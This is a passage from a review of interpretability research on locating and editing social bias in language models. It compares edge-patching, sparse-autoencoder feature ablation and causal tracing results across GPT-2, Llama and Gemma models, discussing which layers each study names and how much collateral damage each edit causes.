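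The wording of a prompt also affects which edges are important. Chandna and colleagues used prompts such as "Afghan people are so", with 224 nationalities, and sentences about 320 professions. Adding "As expected," to the start of the nationality prompt hardly changed its meaning, but the lists of important edges for the two versions had minimal overlap. The two profession sentences differed more in meaning, with a doctor scolded for a mistake in one and praised for a miracle in the other, yet their lists overlapped substantially. The lists for nationality and gender shared almost no edges. In this study too, further training changed which edges were important.

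Research outside bias suggests that such instability is common. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters need for simple tasks such as adding clock times. In one case, switching off a set of heads damaged the answers, and restoring the leading head's activation repaired 82% of the damage. If that head carried the instruction to add, copying its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should have made the model add. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 when the copied activation came from another subtraction prompt. The head evidently carried something general about the prompt instead. A head that matters for a stereotype in one sentence could likewise be doing something less specific than producing that stereotype.

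### Why studies name different layers

Researchers often summarise a search for bias by naming the layers where it is concentrated, but they disagree widely, even about the same model. The table includes *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation* (2025), which measures how far a biasing context shifts the prediction at each layer. Layer numbers start at 0, so GPT-2 Small ends at layer 11 and the Llama models at layer 31.

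| Model | Study | What the researchers scored | Layers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Vig and colleagues | Neurons and heads, separately | First layer for neurons, middle for heads |
| GPT-2 Small | D'Souza | Response to stereotyped words | 0 for attention, 4 for MLPs |
| GPT-2 Small | Chandna and colleagues | Edges, nationality and profession | 2–6 |
| GPT-2 Small | Prama and colleagues | Edges, group names | Peak at 8–9 |
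| Llama-2 7B | Chandna and colleagues | Edges, nationality and profession | 0–11 and 30–31 |
| Llama-2 7B | Prama and colleagues | Edges, group names | 16–23 |
| Llama-3 8B | Prama and colleagues | Edges, group names | 14–23 and 28–31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation* | Shift in prediction | 15–20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gamboa and colleagues | Neurons, effect on the answer | Mostly the last layers |

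Both Llama-2 results come from edge attribution patching, but they have no layer in common. The studies altered their prompts differently. Chandna and colleagues replaced the nationality with "Emirati", for which the models had shown no bias, so both versions of the prompt still named a people. The other study replaced "liberals" with "abc", which also removes the information that the text is about people. Edges that carry this information will score highly whether or not they carry a prejudice.

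The bias measures also differed. Chandna and colleagues counted positive or male words without subtracting negative or female ones. An edge can therefore score highly by making the model more confident in its most likely words, even if it favours neither side. In their Llama-2 results for gender, the highest-scoring edge ran from the last MLP block directly to the output, where a component can make any word more or less likely.

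Even the sets of edges differed, with 1,592,881 in Chandna and colleagues' graph of Llama-2 and 542,257 in Prama and colleagues'. The larger graph has separate edges for three inputs to each attention head: two that determine which tokens the head attends to and one that determines what it copies from them. Prama and colleagues scored only the last of these, so they could miss a bias that works by changing which tokens the head attends to.

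Where bias appears to sit can depend on the type of component examined, even within a single study. D'Souza used the same score and texts to rank attention and MLP units in GPT-2 Small, and listed the top 200 of each type. Layer 0 had the most attention units on the list (30), and layer 4 had the most MLP units (33). Both lists included units from every layer, so neither shows bias confined to one layer.

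Some layers named as the location of bias have only slightly larger effects than other layers. In *It's How You Ask*, the effect of swapping activations is 6.4 to 6.6 on the study's scale in the first eight of 28 layers, but it is still 5.9 at layer 15 and 5.4 at layer 22. A swap in an early layer also changes the input to every later layer, so one would expect a large early effect from almost any difference between two prompts.

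As with the earlier tracing results, some of these studies may be describing different stages of one route. But a layer number means little without the prompts, component type and measure that produced it, and an engineer can't assume it applies to another bias or model.

### What else changes when researchers patch bias edges

To test separability, Prama and colleagues replaced the activations along the highest-scoring edges with those from altered prompts. They did the same with equally many randomly chosen, highly active edges. They then tested whether the models could still judge grammar (the CoLA test) and choose a sensible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag). These are the percentage falls after patching 1% of edges, with the random edges second:

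| Model | Bias score | Grammar | Sensible continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.2 / 1.6 | 9.3 / 13.0 | 7.0 / 5.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | 14.8 / 5.7 | 12.3 / 15.8 | 23.7 / 29.0 |
| Llama-2 7B | 26.4 / 6.3 | 18.2 / 16.4 | 64.2 / 65.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 35.6 / 9.9 | 20.7 / 19.0 | 54.0 / 50.4 |

Patching random edges damaged general language ability about as much as patching the high-scoring ones, so the losses seem to come from disturbing more than 5,000 edges at once in the Llama models, whichever edges they are. This makes it hard to accept, as a finding about bias, the researchers' conclusion that the bias pathways are "functionally entangled" with general language ability. The high-scoring edges still affected the bias score two to four times as much as random ones, which is evidence that the search found something relevant.

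The damage also makes the fall in bias hard to interpret. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that gave every token in Llama-3's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of 128,256. Patching the bias edges raised Llama-3's perplexity by about 101,000, and patching random edges raised it by about 303,000. A model this damaged may give less probability to happy words because it gives less to any sensible word. Prama and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and present the patching as a way to diagnose bias rather than repair the model.

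Chandna and colleagues disturbed 1.2% of the edges in GPT-2 Small (400 edges), but only 0.1% to 0.2% of those in GPT-2 Large (1,000) and Llama-2 (3,000). The damage to other language skills varied widely. With the reworded nationality prompt, Llama-2's bias fell by 35.4%, while its scores for grammar and for recognising names of people and places changed by only 0.01%. With the original nationality prompt, GPT-2 Small's bias fell by a similar 35.9%, but its scores fell by 22.6% on grammar and 20.4% on recognising names. GPT-2 Large's bias rose by 8.9% with the same prompt.

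Part of the loss on grammar may come from the replacement activations rather than from removing the original ones. For that test, the researchers took the replacements from copies of the sentences with every noun changed to "XYZ". Activations from the wrong nouns could make a model worse at judging grammar even if the edges had no other use.

### Removing stereotypes while keeping names

In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller edited sparse autoencoder features and got a more encouraging result for race and gender. They gave Gemma-2-9B-IT lists of eight words and told it to label each one. The model labeled 400 names by race or gender, and the dataset supplied the correct answers. It also labeled 41 professions by race or gender, where no answer is correct, so any pattern in the labels is a stereotype. Finally, it labeled each profession with the level of education the job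 requires, where some answers are better than others.

They measured bias in the profession labels by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of proportions match and grows as they move apart:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_c P(c) \log \frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

$P(c)$ is the share of answers in category $c$, and $R(c)$ is the share it should have. $R(c)$ is equal across categories for race and gender, and is based on US labour statistics for education.

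The researchers chose 100 features per layer in two ways. They used attribution to find features with a large effect on the answer, and correlation to find features that are active when a particular group is involved. They then set these features to zero at the last token of each word the model had to label.

| Features removed | Change in bias in profession labels | Accuracy on names |
|---|---|---|
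| Race, by attribution | −34.2% | 94.9% to 92.9% |
| Race, by correlation | +23.6% | 94.9% to 95.2% |
| Gender, by attribution | −6.1% | 87.3% to 88.0% |
| Education, by attribution | +75.5% | not applicable |
| Education, by correlation | −30.7% | not applicable |

The race and gender features in the table came from the name tasks. Removing the attribution features for race cut stereotypes by a third and lowered accuracy by two points, so the bias seems to separate well from useful knowledge. The correlation features, which encode race most clearly, were the wrong ones to remove.

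When Shan and Mueller removed the education features chosen by attribution, the model's answers shifted heavily towards a bachelor's degree, whatever the profession. Before the removal, it answered that teachers need a bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a master's 25% of the time. Afterwards, it always answered a bachelor's degree. They call this "prior collapse" and conclude that each kind of bias needs its own method.

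The contrast may arise partly because race and education bias are measured against different ideals. Suppose an edit makes the model's answers depend less on the profession. If this spreads the race labels more evenly, measured race bias falls, because the ideal is equal shares. The same loss of information raises measured education bias, because the ideal answers match each job to the degree it needs. The high accuracy on names shows that the edit didn't damage the model indiscriminately, but it may also have removed useful knowledge about professions along with any prejudice.

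The most influential features responded to dates, programming syntax and technical language, not to race or gender. Shan and Mueller suggest that formal language serves as a proxy for competence, which the model links to particular groups. These features might also help the model handle a rigidly formatted list. Removing the attribution features for gender and profession raised the perplexity of the output by 70.5%, but removing the race features in the table raised it by only 3.4%.

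The race result reversed when the model had to write the label before the word, as in "Asian - engineer". In that format, removing any of the sets of race features the researchers tested increased racial bias and lowered accuracy on names. The separation they found is therefore unstable, because it depends on whether the label or the word comes first.

The gender result held up better. Winogender tests whether a model can tell which person a pronoun refers to. Removing the features chosen by attribution raised accuracy from 69.6% to 79.6% on the 240 sentences that contradict a stereotype, and from 78.5% to 81.4% overall. The other ways of choosing features did almost as well, with accuracy between 78.3% and 78.9% on the same sentences. Removing random features for comparison would show how much the choice matters.

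### Does the unit edited explain the difference?

An edge carries everything one component passes to another, which could include many features at once. Editing single features should in principle be more precise. Evidence for this comes from Marks and colleagues' biography classifier, where removing features worked much better than removing the same number of neurons.

But the two studies differ in too many other ways to compare directly. Prama and colleagues disturbed thousands of edges and tested general language ability. Shan and Mueller changed activations only at chosen tokens and tested mainly whether the model still recognised names. Nobody knows how Gemma would have done on HellaSwag after Shan and Mueller's edit, or whether the patched Llama models could still recognise names.

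Chandna and colleagues' results are also evidence that the choice between editing edges and editing features doesn't fully explain how much damage an edit does. They edited edges too, and in one case reduced Llama-2's bias by a third with almost no measured damage. How much of the model an edit disturbs probably matters at least as much as whether it targets edges or features. A fair comparison would use each kind of edit to reduce the same bias in the same model by the same amount, then compare the damage on the same tests.

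### Does finding a bias show where to edit?

Even a stable, well-separated location may not be the best place to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could already recall.

They located each fact by causal tracing. For a prompt about the Space Needle, they added noise to the words "Space Needle" so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". They then restored the original MLP activations a few layers at a time and recorded how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned. They treated layers that restored more of this probability as carrying more of the fact.

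They then used ROME, an editing method that rewrites the weights of a single MLP layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best in the layers where tracing locates the fact. At layer 6, the default choice, the correlation between tracing strength and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

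This is partly a ceiling effect, because ROME succeeded at least 96% of the time in every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. The researchers therefore also tried other kinds of edit, including erasing and strengthening facts. For these, the choice of layer explained less of the variation in success, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the share explained. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, that some happen to, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They warn that the result may not extend to larger models or beyond short English prompts about facts.

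Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment for bias, which would mean tracing hundreds of stereotypes one by one and comparing each trace with how well a weight edit worked. Chintam and colleagues came close when they retrained the attention heads they had located in GPT-2 Small. This worked better than retraining random heads on one bias test and worse on another.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a related experiment. Given the context "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six models were more likely to continue with "I'm going to stay in my room" than "Imma stay in my room". The researchers used causal tracing to choose four layers in each model and added a direction for the dialect to the activations there. Steering these layers worked better than steering random layers, middle layers or a single layer, by 2 to 5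 points. However, the researchers also weighted each traced layer by its importance, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of layer choice. Steering activations also differs from rewriting the model's weights.

Some engineers choose which layer to edit by criteria other than where the bias was found. BiasEdit changes a model's weights so that stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences become equally likely. The BiasEdit paper traced stereotypes mainly to MLP blocks, with associations between words in the lower layers. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025), which compared debiasing methods, instead applied BiasEdit to the second-to-last layer of each model, to balance its effect on bias against disruption to the model. It also found that reducing one kind of bias can make others worse, so successfully editing the targeted stereotype is not enough to show that it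 is separable from the rest of what the model has learned.

### Which models researchers have looked inside

Tracing and editing require access to a model's activations or weights, so nearly all of this evidence comes from models whose weights are public. Most of these models are small. GPT-2 has at most 1.6 billion parameters, and the other models in the layer table have 7 or 8 billion. Shan and Mueller's main model has 9 billion, and they couldn't repeat the edits on Llama models because the available autoencoders gave attribution scores that were zero or too low to use. Karvonen and Marks edited models of up to 27 billion parameters, and the dialect study used models of up to 70 billion.

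Outside researchers can usually measure only the outputs of the leading commercial models, as Karvonen and Marks did when they found hiring gaps in GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. Prama and colleagues compared four models, and their results give some reason to expect less stability in larger ones. But the four also differ in design and training data, and the researchers warn against treating the pattern as a scaling law.
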